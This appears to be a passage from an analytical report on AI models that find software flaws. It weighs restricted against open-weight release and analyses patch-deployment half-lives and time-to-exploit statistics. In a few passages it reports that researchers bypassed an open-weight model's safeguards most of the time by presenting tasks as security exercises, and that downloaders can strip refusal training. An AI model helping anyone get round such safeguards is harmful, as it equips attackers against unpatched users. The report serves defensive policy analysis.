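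Lambert is right that some early warnings were too strong, but GLM-5.3 is a weak test of his claim about April. By the time its weights came out, defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws, so a quiet September could mean that the restriction worked. It could also mean that attackers were still learning to use the model, or had already used it without anyone noticing. The Firefox experiment supports a more modest version of his argument. An attacker with a working exploit still has to lure people to the page and profit from their files.

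### What open-weight developers have done

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Selected security partners could test the model in controlled settings before the release. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quoted a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

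Two weeks allows some testing but little patching. At a patch half-life of 30 days, about 72% of machines would still have lacked a fix after two weeks, even if the vendor had shipped it on the first day. The delay was also only a partial restriction. Interconnects reported on the day of the announcement that customers of Z.ai's coding subscription could already use the model.

As long as Z.ai runs the model on its own computers, it can screen requests and monitor the model's reasoning. But when Ament and colleagues presented their task as a security exercise, no provider blocked them, including Z.ai. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the comparison, but Epoch's experience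 is consistent with the result. Z.ai acknowledged that once it released the weights, it couldn't control how people used or changed the model.

Moonshot tried to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account of measuring and reducing this ability unusually frank for a product launch.

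People who download a model can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests, while restoring a skill that has been removed takes suitable training material and a lot of computing, especially for a model this large. But Moonshot removed little of the model's hacking skill. In AISI's December tests, the weakened model still performed about as well as Mythos 5 and refused none of the tasks. Much of what a model needs for hacking is probably ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

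Such precautions also work only until another developer releases an equally capable model without them. If Z.ai had held GLM-5.3 back for a year, attackers could have used Kimi K3.1 Pro from November. A longer delay would still have helped, because ten more weeks is about two half-lives for software with a patch half-life of 35 days. But no open-weight developer can extend the head start much on its own.

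Defenders benefit from open-weight models as well. Axios reported that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the safeguards on US models blocked its requests. Hospitals and small software projects that AI developers haven't approved to use restricted models can also run open-weight ones. But attackers can download the same models on the same day, so these models give defenders no head start.

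### Whether a stronger model renews the head start

By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5, closed models had improved further. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, but Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could. Closed models are also still improving in general ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch's index in November.

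This suggests an optimistic view of restricted release. If closed models stay about five months ahead, defenders who receive each new one immediately will always have about five months to deal with the flaws that only the newest model can find. AISI's finding that the gap has held since July supports this, though it rests on a handful of models and the gap had narrowed before then.

The renewed head start covers only the new flaws. In an invented example, an April model can find 100 flaws in a product, and a September model can find those and 40 more. Attackers get the equivalent of the April model in September. If the vendor has fixed 70 of the first 100 flaws by then, defenders have a fresh five months to work on the 40 new ones but no head start left on the 30 still unfixed. The September model may help the vendor fix those 30 faster, but attackers can now look for them too. Machines that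 haven't installed the 70 existing fixes are also still open to attack.

The newest model may add little to attackers' ability to turn patches into exploits. If attackers need two days per exploit and the patch half-life is 30 days, the average machine is exposed for about 41 days per exploited patch. A better model that cut the two days to one hour would raise that to only about 43 days. Keeping the better model from attackers therefore reduces average exposure by about two days for any patch that an open-weight model can already exploit. The reduction is far larger for patches that open-weight models can't yet exploit, which may include many of Chrome's.

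While the restriction lasts, defenders with the stronger model will publish more fixes, which attackers can study with their weaker one. That can leave users who update slowly worse off, unless attackers would soon have found the same flaws themselves. GLM-5.3 repeatedly found the unpublished Firefox flaw, which suggests that attackers sometimes would. They are less likely to find a flaw in the first few months if only a much stronger model can find it, so an early fix is harder to justify for users who won't install it in that time.

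The value of a renewed head start also depends on how well protected the target is. Since July, an open-weight model has occasionally been able to take over a small, weakly defended network. By November, another could sometimes do the same to a small network with basic protections. Only closed models have solved Zero Energy, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that they faced no active defenders and had some extra access because of a set-up error. Restricting the newest models in December 2026 therefore helps organisations with strong defences most, and these also tend to patch quickly. A town council running an unpatched mail server gains very little, because attackers can probably break in with a model they have already downloaded.

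## How quickly fixes reach users' machines

Seven months after an update ships, almost every browser in daily use has it, but some flaws in network equipment remain unpatched on most affected devices. Measurements of patching also differ widely for similar machines because researchers count different things and start timing at different points.

### Early measurements

Windows users patched quickly once Microsoft made updates automatic. In *Planet Scale Software Updates* (2006), Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues studied requests from roughly 300 million computers to Microsoft's update servers. A computer with automatic updates turned on checked for new patches about every 20 hours, or soon after starting up if it had missed a check. After Microsoft released a security patch in January 2006, the share of users who still needed it fell below 20% within two days. In August 2004, when Microsoft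 was just making automatic updates the default, fewer than 5% of the people who downloaded a major Windows update had all the earlier patches.

The figures cover only computers that contacted the update servers. Companies often turn off automatic updates, so the figures leave out many of their machines.

Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *The Attack of the Clones*, used five years of records from Symantec's security software on 8.4 million Windows computers. They identified the versions of ten common programs on each computer from its program files, and tracked 1,593 vulnerabilities as patched versions replaced the old ones. The median time to patch half of the vulnerable computers was 45 days. It was 18 days for security analysts' computers and 24 days for software developers' computers.

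| Program | Half of computers patched | 90% patched | Share of updates that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 days | 246 days | 93% |
| Firefox | 36 days | 179 days | 39% |
| Microsoft Word | 79 days | 799 days | 50% |
| Safari | 123 days | 651 days | 23% |
| Adobe Flash | 247 days | 689 days | 5% |

The median time to each percentage includes only the updates that reached it. Firefox appears to reach 90% faster than Chrome only because most Firefox updates never reached 90% during the study and so are left out of its median.

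Nappa and colleagues found a recorded exploit for 54 of the vulnerabilities, and the median exploit appeared 19 days after disclosure. In the median case, at most 14% of computers had the patch when the exploit appeared. The true share was probably lower, since exploits often circulate before anyone records them. A typical attacker in those years would therefore have gained few extra targets by having an exploit instantly. An attacker's speed matters much more against software that most people update within days.

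In Symantec's records, even Chrome took eight months to update 90% of copies. Earlier research had found that 97% of active copies updated within 21 days. It used the version number a browser reports when it visits a website, as Frei (2009) did with Google's server logs, whereas Symantec's records also included copies that were installed but rarely opened. An unused copy is mostly harmless, although Nappa and colleagues described two attacks that make a computer run one. The 21-day figure is the better guide for attacks through ordinary web pages, and it implies that the number of unpatched active copies halves about every four days.

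Web servers followed a similar pattern after Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let outsiders read a server's memory. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014, and the hundred most popular websites all had the fix within 48 hours. At about that time, scans of the million most popular sites found that 11.5% of those offering encrypted connections were still vulnerable, down from between 24% and 55% at disclosure. Site owners had therefore dealt with the flaw on at least half of the vulnerable sites in about two days. The share took another eight weeks to fall to 3.1%.

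A few hosting companies accounted for much of the patching across the internet. In late April, the vulnerable share of encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a single day, mainly because some of these companies patched large numbers of machines at once. Telling a few such companies about a flaw early could protect many sites.

Many smaller server owners never patched Heartbleed. According to ITPro's *Heartbleed bug still a risk for 300,000 unpatched servers*, the researcher Robert Graham found that the number of vulnerable servers fell from about 600,000 to 318,239 within a month, and then by only another 9,000. "People have stopped even trying to patch," Graham wrote.

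### What a half-life hides

A half-life describes how fast patching starts but misses how much it slows later. Chrome fixes took 15 days to reach half of computers and 246 days to reach 90%. If half of the remaining computers had been patched every 15 days, the fixes would have reached 90% by day 50.

The usual cause is a mixture of quick and slow owners. Suppose the patching half-life is five days for 80% of machines and 200 days for the other 20%. Half of all machines would have the patch after a week, so the overall half-life would look like seven days. If patching continued at that rate, about one machine in 7,000 would lack the patch after 90 days. With this mixture, about 15% would still lack it, nearly all of them in the slow group.

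The pattern is similar on company machines. Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, analysed more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations. Each record tracks one flaw on one machine, and all the flaws are on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives these figures for critical flaws in 2025.

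| Time since the flaw joined the KEV list | Machines still unpatched |
|---|---|
| Same day | 85% |
| 7 days | 63% |
| 21 days | 33% |
| 90 days | 12% |

The share of machines still unpatched has a half-life of about 15 days for the first three weeks and about 47 days after that. If the early pace had continued, under 2% of machines would have remained unpatched on day 90. The exposure formula used earlier assumes one constant half-life, so it underestimates companies' exposure.

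The averages also show that some machines are patched very late. If unpatched machines were patched at a constant rate, the average time to patch would be 1.4 times the median. For Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a framework for building business applications, the average was 266 days, 5.4 times the median. For a 2023 flaw in WinRAR, a program for compressing files, about 15% of the machines remained unpatched a year after disclosure.

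The Qualys curve could be off in either direction. CISA often lists a flaw well after the patch comes out, so more time may have passed since the patch than the table shows. But organisations have more reason to hurry over a flaw that attackers are already using. When a defender with early access to an AI model finds a flaw that nobody has attacked, it won't be on the list, and administrators may leave it for later. This matters less for Windows, where one monthly update combines many fixes.

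### Whether more patches mean slower patching

Companies patched more slowly in 2025. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026), head of threat research at Qualys, reports that 35% of known exploited flaws were still open 28 days after listing, up from 27% in 2024. The number of cases, counting each flaw on each machine separately, rose by 78% to 527 million. But the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days.

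Abbasi argues that security staff can't do any more by hand, so extra work piles up. If so, a rush of patches for AI-found flaws would lengthen the half-life of all of them, including the urgent ones. But Qualys says its data covered more of its customers' machines over time, and the newly covered machines may have been the neglected ones. Abbasi's totals also imply that about 45% of cases were still open after 28 days in 2022, so 2025 was better than 2022, though worse than 2024. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has a commercial reason to stress the limits of manual work.

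None of this evidence covers the period since AI developers began giving defenders their models first. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's announcement of its latest Data Breach Investigations Report, notes that the report's data are from 2025 and predate the newest models.

### Nine days, 43 days or 87 days

The nine-day median is much shorter than Verizon's median of 43 days for the same sort of flaw, partly because Verizon appears to count how long an organisation takes to fix a flaw on every affected machine. If a company has 16 affected machines and patches half of the remaining ones every ten days, it will have patched eight by day ten but still have one left on day 40.

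The 43-day median probably understates how long organisations take to fix flaws fully. CyberScoop reports that the 13,000 or more organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Another 58% were partly fixed and 16% were untouched, according to a news report reposted by Blizine (2026). If only 26% were fully fixed, half of all cases can't have been complete by day 43, so the median presumably covers only the completed ones.

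The credit-rating company Moody's found that known exploited flaws took a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). That is about twice Verizon's figure. A delay this long would use up most of a four-month head start even if the fix shipped in the first month.

Snapshots of unfixed flaws can make patching look slower still, because flaws that are never fixed accumulate in them. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) describes data on 1,293 firms from the security company Detectify. Between 86% and 97% of the firms' unfixed serious flaws were more than 90 days old, but this doesn't show that firms rarely patch within three months. If a firm learns of 100 flaws a month, fixes 95 of them in a week and never fixes the other five, about 86% of its open flaws will be more than 90 days old after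 four years.

### What each method can see

Internet scans reach only machines that accept connections from the public internet. They can count web servers and the gateways that staff use to connect from home, but not the browser on a laptop or a medical scanner on a hospital's internal network. Scans can also miss vulnerable machines that they do reach. One Heartbleed scanner had a bug that recorded a server as safe whenever the test timed out, which caused it to miss between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers.

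Telemetry from security companies covers internal machines, but only those of their customers. An organisation that pays someone to look for unpatched flaws probably patches faster than one that doesn't. Symantec's sample was also skewed geographically, with 56% of the computers in the United States. Software makers can often count the installed copies of each version of their own products, but outsiders find this difficult because, as *Who is left behind* explains, applications have no standard way of reporting their version to a server.

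Breach reports describe organisations that attackers have already broken into. Verizon found that 31% of breaches in its latest report began with a software vulnerability. That figure helps in judging what attackers prefer, but it doesn't show how long it takes to patch half of the vulnerable machines. Verizon's patching figures come from outside its breach cases, and Qualys supplied the curve for known exploited flaws, so they have the same bias towards customers of security companies.

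Surveys cover organisations whose systems nobody scans, but they rely on respondents knowing and admitting how slowly they patch. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency in which 45% of IT service providers said they took more than three months to patch critical systems. These companies often run other organisations' computers, so their delays may affect many customers.

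### Windows fleets, phones and equipment

Windows Autopatch typically offers a patch to 90% of enrolled company computers by day seven and forces a restart on day 11. If every device installed the patch as soon as it received the offer, the half-life would be about two days, but many users may wait for the forced restart.

Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its full Windows exploits before any of these devices received the update. Even so, a well-run fleet would be exposed for only about a week, and only to attackers who already had access to one of its machines. An organisation could shorten the exposure by forcing the restart sooner, but this would interrupt people's work and leave less time to notice a faulty update.

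Organisations outside such schemes vary more. *Mean Time to Breach* (Vakulov, 2026) cites a survey by Automox, another seller of patching software. Half of the organisations took five days or more to patch their systems or didn't know how long it took. Only one in ten took less than a day.

Fixes probably reach browser users faster now than they did in the studies of 2009 and 2015. Firefox now downloads fixes in the background and needs only a restart, so the slowest users are mostly people who leave it open for weeks. A single half-life for all phones would mean little, because a new phone that installs monthly updates overnight may get fixes almost as quickly as a browser, while one that its maker no longer supports will never get them.

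Network edge devices are the firewalls, gateways and similar equipment between an organisation's network and the internet. They are among the slowest machines to get patches, though attackers can reach them directly. In Qualys' data, the median time to patch a flaw in the software that runs many Cisco routers and switches was 232 days, and for a flaw in F5's traffic-management equipment it was 231 days. Attackers exploited the Cisco flaw 30 days before disclosure and the F5 flaw four days after it.

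Qualys chose these flaws as bad cases, so 230 days is not the norm for edge devices. A summary by Random Chaos gives a median of 232 days for infrastructure in general, compared with under 14 days for laptops and other staff machines. That figure matches the Cisco one, which suggests that someone may have applied the result for one flaw to a whole category. Tenable (2025), a security company that studied 17 edge-device flaws for Verizon's 2025 report, also found that patching often lagged by months. Edge devices accounted for 22% of that year's breaches through known vulnerabilities, up from 3% the year before.

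Industrial and medical equipment may receive fixes even more slowly. Xiao and colleagues say the main causes are fixed maintenance windows, firmware that only the vendor can change, and guarantees that the equipment will keep running. They give no figures, but if a plant installs patches only during a yearly shutdown, a new patch waits six months on average.

### Why organisations wait

Administrators have good reasons not to install every patch immediately. An update can break other software that relies on the old version, and an untested patch that takes down a payroll or hospital records system may do more damage than the attacks it was meant to prevent. Dumitraș (2015), who worked on the study of Symantec's data, describes this as a conflict between security and reliability. An update system has to shorten the time that machines are vulnerable without breaking other software.

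Testing takes staff time, and restarting a server means finding an hour when nobody needs it. Much of the delay, however, comes from administration rather than caution. In a survey of 300 IT and security professionals in the United States and Britain by the software company Vicarius, 75% of responses to critical flaws ended in an administrative step, such as opening a ticket for another team, and not in a repair (Mitchell, 2026, *Vicarius finds 79% hit by known vulnerability incidents*). In the Automox survey, 42% of teams tracked patches with spreadsheets and separate dashboards, and only 6% of organisations had fully automated the work. Both companies sell automation, but their findings are plausible because a security team often finds the flaw on a machine that a different department runs.

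Old systems are harder to protect. About a third of the organisations in the Automox survey named legacy systems and accumulated technical shortcuts as an obstacle to more automation, and similar shares named budgets and skills. If the maker has stopped supporting a product, there may be no patch, and the owner must then replace the product, isolate it or accept the risk.

Some of the longest delays occur when the vulnerable software is part of another product. A company may not know that an application it runs was built with Spring, and if it bought the application, it usually has to wait for the supplier to release a new version. Heartbleed affected printers, security cameras, firewalls and at least one sales system for pizza restaurants, because they all contained OpenSSL.

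Shared code also helps attackers who study patches. Nappa and colleagues found 80 vulnerabilities in code that two programs shared. The second program got its patch a median of 11 days after the first, and at most 118 days after. During that time, an attacker could use the first patch to build an exploit for the second program, whose users had no patch to install. In all 69 vulnerabilities that affected both Firefox and the email program Thunderbird, Firefox got its patch earlier or on the same day. A defender who uses an AI model to find a flaw in a shared library therefore protects more people by getting all the affected products to release their fixes together.

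### Who can be patched in time

If the fix ships on day 60, as in some of the earlier examples, a head start of four to seven months leaves users two to five months to install it. The last column below shows how many machines would still be unpatched when the head start ends.

| System | Half-life | Tail | Still unpatched after two to five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers in daily use | About 4 days | 3% after three weeks | Under 3% |
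| Windows computers on Autopatch | Roughly 2 to 11 days | Devices that are switched off or fail to update | Probably few |
| Popular websites (Heartbleed) | Under 2 days, then about a month | 6–13% of the vulnerable sites after two months | 13% or less |
| Company systems, known exploited flaws | About 15 days, then 47 | 12% after 90 days | About 9–19% |
| Network edge devices, slow cases | About 230 days | More than a year | 64–84% |
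| Phones | Depends on the maker | Unsupported phones never get the fix | Unknown |
| Industrial and medical equipment | About six months with one maintenance stop a year | Equipment that nobody can patch | 59–84% with one stop a year |

The figures for company systems combine the Qualys curve with Abbasi's finding that the share of unpatched machines levels off at about 9%. The range for edge devices assumes a constant pace of patching, and the range for industrial equipment assumes that maintenance stops are spread evenly over the year.

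Browsers, well-managed Windows fleets and large websites can be almost fully patched within a head start of four to seven months, and often in less than four. Seven months is too short for edge devices patched as slowly as those in the Cisco and F5 cases, and for most equipment with yearly maintenance. Even if the fix shipped on the first day of a seven-month head start, slightly more than half of those edge devices would still be vulnerable at the end.

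Ordinary companies are harder to protect, because an attacker often needs only one unpatched machine to get in. If a company has 16 affected machines and each has a 10% chance of still lacking the patch, the chance that at least one is unpatched is about 81%. Most companies can therefore remain open to attack even when 90% of machines have the fix.

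## What time-to-exploit figures show

In experiments, the strongest AI models turn some patches into working exploits within hours. To learn whether real attackers have sped up too, security companies track time-to-exploit, the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to the first known attack that uses the flaw. The best-known estimate, from the Google-owned breach investigation firm Mandiant, is an average of minus seven days for 2025, meaning the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

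Security companies' headline time-to-exploit figures measure different things, and none isolates n-days, the flaws that attackers exploit after a fix exists. Some people conclude that patching can no longer keep up. According to Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026), defenders now do all their patching work "after the adversary is already inside". Three other security companies report 5, 44 and 120 days for the same year.

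### Four ways to time an exploit

Mandiant measures from the vendor's patch release to the first known exploitation, so zero-days count as negative numbers. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* measures from disclosure to the first observed exploitation. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counts from the day a flaw's entry appears in the public CVE catalogue. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) counts from the same day, but stops only when CISA adds the flaw to its KEV list.

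| Company | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch release | First known exploitation | Exploited flaws with a usable date; the selection rules have changed | Mean of 63 days (2018–19), −7 (2025) |
| Flashpoint | Disclosure | First observed exploitation | Exploited flaws that Flashpoint tracks | Mean of 745 days (2020), 44 (2025) |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | First evidence of exploitation | Every flaw with its first such evidence that year, however old | Exploited on or before publication: 23.6% (2024), 28.96% (2025) |
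| Rapid7 | CVE publication | Addition to CISA's KEV list | Flaws rated 7 to 10 for severity, published that year and later listed | Median of 8.5 days (2024), 5.0 (2025) |

Suppose a vendor patches a flaw on 1 March and attackers first use it on 3 March. Its CVE entry is published on 5 March, and CISA lists the flaw on 12 March. Mandiant would record an n-day with a time-to-exploit of two days. VulnCheck would count it among flaws exploited before CVE publication, and Rapid7 would record the seven days from CVE publication to CISA's listing. VulnCheck warns that flaws exploited on the day of publication are not all zero-days.

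The companies also learn of different attacks. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239, and gives 82 for CISA's list. VulnCheck also reports that disclosures grew 45% compared with the previous half-year, while Flashpoint reports 8%.

### How Mandiant's average fell below zero

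*Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) covers 60 flaws that attackers exploited, or that received a CVE number, between January 2018 and September 2019. Attackers used 58% of them before a patch existed, so the median flaw was a zero-day. The average time-to-exploit for the period was nevertheless 63 days, according to Duo's *Time-to-Exploit*.

A few very late attacks can produce an average of 63 days. Some flaws with CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012 were first seen in attacks in 2019. One flaw exploited nine years after its patch adds about 55 days to the average of 60 flaws, so it could account for most of the 63 days if Mandiant counted the full delay. Mandiant later studied only flaws disclosed in 2021 and 2022, and then only those disclosed in 2023, so neither sample could include a nine-year delay. Some of the fall in the average may therefore come from the change in which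 flaws Mandiant counted.

Zero-days can do the rest. The invented samples below each contain ten flaws.

| Sample | Average for zero-days | Average for n-days | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 zero-days, 4 n-days | −20 days | 60 days | 12 days |
| 8 zero-days, 2 n-days | −20 days | 60 days | −4 days |
| 6 zero-days, 4 n-days, with zero-day attacks traced further back | −45 days | 60 days | −3 days |
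| 9 zero-days, 1 n-day, with slower n-day exploitation | −20 days | 90 days | −9 days |

In the second and third rows, the average falls below zero even though attackers take just as long to exploit a patched flaw. In the last row, attackers take longer, yet the average falls furthest.

Something similar seems to have happened in 2021 and 2022. Mandiant's average fell from 44 days to 32, but its researchers thought n-day exploitation might have slowed slightly. They attributed the fall to the high proportion of zero-days, which is only a partial explanation because that proportion had barely changed, from 61% to 62%. The average also depended on seven flaws that still had no patch, for which the researchers stopped counting days at the end of the year. Without that cut-off, the average would have been 20 days instead of 32, a difference as large as the fall from 44.

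Mandiant's reports contain enough detail to track n-days separately through 2023. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, lists 97 zero-days and 41 n-days for that year. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports how soon attackers exploited the n-days.

| Period | Average for all flaws | Share that were zero-days | Share of n-days exploited within about a month |
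|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 58% | 64% |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days | 61% | 41% ("within weeks") |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 62% | 31% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% | 56% |

The 64% and 31% are calculated from Mandiant's published counts and percentages. The overall average time-to-exploit fell from each period to the next, while the share of n-days exploited within a month halved and then rose most of the way back. The share exploited within a week was about 29% in both 2018–19 and 2023.

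Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* attributes the 2023 drop in time-to-exploit partly to faster n-day exploitation. This is consistent with the figures when 2023 is compared with 2021–22, but not when it is compared with 2018–19. The samples are small, with only about 25 n-days in the earliest, so n-day exploitation could have become moderately faster or slower without the change showing in the figures.

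Very late exploitation became rarer. About a quarter of the n-days in the 2021–22 sample went more than six months before their first known attack, compared with two of the 41 in 2023. Some of that difference may disappear as researchers learn of more late attacks on flaws from 2023.

Mandiant's average then fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Attackers do now routinely strike before a patch exists, as Kutscher (2026) infers from the latest figure in *M-Trends 2026*, but they also did when the average was 63 days.

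A surge in zero-days doesn't obviously explain the fall in average time-to-exploit since 2023. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reports Google's counts of 106 zero-days in use in 2021 and 97 in 2023, and Suzu Labs cites a Google count of 90 for 2025. The average could still have fallen because Mandiant's sample contained fewer n-days, because attackers exploited n-days faster, or because investigators traced zero-day attacks further back. Kutscher describes intrusions on network equipment that lasted nearly 400 days. In a sample of 138 flaws, tracing one attack to 400 days before the patch instead of the day of the patch lowers the average by about three days.

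### Other sharp falls

Flashpoint's average time-to-exploit fell every year, from 745 days in 2020 to 518, 405, 296, 115 and then 44 in 2025. More than 80% of the exploited flaws it tracked over the past four years were n-days, so its average should depend much less on zero-days than Mandiant's does. But Flashpoint doesn't say whether it assigns a flaw to the year of disclosure or the year of exploitation. If it uses the year of disclosure, recent flaws have had little time to be exploited late, which would lower the averages for recent years.

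This could create an apparent acceleration almost as steep as Flashpoint's even if attackers never changed. Suppose that every January, vendors disclose four flaws, which attackers first exploit after 10 days, 100 days, two years and four years respectively. Someone checking at the end of 2025 would see all four attacks on the 2020 flaws and calculate an average of 575 days. Only the first two attacks on the 2025 flaws would have happened by then, so their average would be 55 days.

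Rapid7's median would fall if CISA confirmed attacks and updated its list more quickly, even if attackers were no faster. VulnCheck often finds evidence of exploitation days, months or years before CISA lists a flaw. Flaws published in 2024 have also had a year longer to be listed than those published in 2025, and late additions raise the mean. This may help explain why Rapid7's mean fell from 61 days to 28.5.

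Rapid7 also reports that attackers exploited 146 severe flaws published in 2025, up from 71 the year before and seven in 2022. The 2022 figure can't be close to complete, because Rapid7 (2023) examined 50 notable flaws from that year and found that attackers used 28 of them within a week of disclosure. Much of the twentyfold increase since then must therefore come from better records. The median time-to-exploit for those 50 flaws was one day, so attackers were already moving fast against the most attractive targets.

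Rapid7 also uses EPSS, a public system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, to argue that exploitation is accelerating. The number of flaws with an estimated chance of at least 70% but no known exploitation fell from 338 in 2024 to 65 in 2025. Rapid7 infers that attackers now use such flaws almost immediately. But average EPSS scores also fell, even among flaws that attackers had exploited, so fewer flaws would have reached 70% even if attackers had not sped up.

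In VulnCheck's data, the share of flaws exploited on or before the day their CVE entries were published rose by about five percentage points in 2025, equal to roughly 47 of the year's 884 flaws. VulnCheck published the entries for 81 of the 884, including some for neglected flaws in security cameras. When someone creates an entry because attacks are already under way, the flaw counts as exploited before publication, even if it has been publicly known for years. A few dozen such entries could explain the whole rise. VulnCheck judged the overall timing "highly consistent" with 2024.

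The remaining 628 flaws were first exploited after publication, 80 of them within a month and 320 after more than a year, which suggests that many attackers are in no hurry. VulnCheck added new sources of attack reports during the year, and these may have revealed old attacks as well as recent ones. Still, the long delays show why an organisation can't ignore a patch just because no attacks were seen in the first few weeks.

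### Most flaws never attract an attack

Time-to-exploit figures cover only flaws known to have been exploited, which are a small fraction of all flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months. The ratio was 1.9% a year earlier and had peaked at 2.7% in late 2023.

The 1.4% only approximates the share of flaws that attackers will ever use. Many of the 495 flaws were older, and attackers may still exploit some of the new ones. When disclosures grow quickly, the ratio falls at first even if each flaw remains just as likely to be exploited. The ratio also leaves out undetected attacks. But the true share would have to be many times higher for most patches to lead to an attack. Rapid7 finds known exploitation for only 0.8% of the severe flaws published in 2025.

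VulnCheck found about the same exploitation rate for flaws discovered with AI, 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. By early November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)).

If attackers exploit only 1.4% of flaws, the earlier figure of 42 days' exposure from a one-day exploit falls to an average of about 0.6 days per published flaw. If they exploited 5%, the average would rise to about two days. That is a bigger increase than the rough doubling from faster exploit-building, so AI could do more harm by leading attackers to exploit many flaws they used to ignore than by speeding up attacks on the few they already choose.

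### Looking for a break in 2026

If AI had abruptly changed attackers' behaviour, time-to-exploit figures might change sharply after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, or after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. Data from 2025 are a useful baseline. Kutscher reports that Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, although attackers were using it for some tasks.

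VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 show no clear change from earlier years. The share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before publication fell back to 23.43%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, even though far more CVEs were being published. Garrity concludes that AI's effect so far has been "real but modest".

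VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation does point towards faster attacks, falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in 2026. But a shift of about five in every hundred exploited flaws could have caused that drop, because few flaws are exploited around the median time. In 2025, 38% of exploited flaws had been attacked by day 31 and 50% by day 120. If attacks were spread evenly between those dates, about 45% had been attacked by day 80, compared with 50% in 2026.

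In August, Rapid7 (2026) reported a much bigger change, announcing that "newly exploited vulnerabilities jumped from 8% to 40%" in the second quarter. It is unclear from the headline what the percentages are shares of, so it doesn't establish that attackers took less time. Rapid7 also found that 62% of the exploited flaws needed no action by the victim, up from 53% a year earlier. Such flaws suit automated attacks, but attackers can automate such attacks without AI.

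Even a real jump that quarter would be hard to attribute to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had restricted access to it. Other models were improving at the same time, and some were public. A flat result is equally weak evidence that powerful models are harmless, because most attackers did not yet have one as strong as Mythos Preview. The more informative period began in late August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. VulnCheck's half-year data end before then, in June, and the yearly averages from Mandiant and Flashpoint end at 2025.

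Disclosures have meanwhile surged. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November. Its ratio for the first half of the year implies that about 35,000 of them had appeared by the end of June, and so about 58,000 appeared in the roughly four months that followed. If attackers eventually exploited 1.4% of those 58,000, there would be about 800 more exploited flaws, even if attackers had become no faster or less selective. A larger number of exploited flaws in late 2026 would therefore not be enough to show a break in the trend. The share of CVEs exploited within a fixed time of publication would be a better test.

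Individual cases of fast exploitation don't settle the question either. Suzu Labs cites a 2026 flaw in LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, that attackers exploited within 36 hours of the advisory. But Metrick and colleagues found two flaws from 2018 that attackers exploited within hours of the patch.

### Measuring n-days alone

The existing series indicate that some attackers could exploit attractive n-day flaws within days, or even hours, long before the current AI models. Many other flaws had no known attack for months or years. Mandiant's figures up to 2023 show no steady acceleration, and VulnCheck's early-exploitation count was still flat in the first half of 2026. None of this rules out a change since then.

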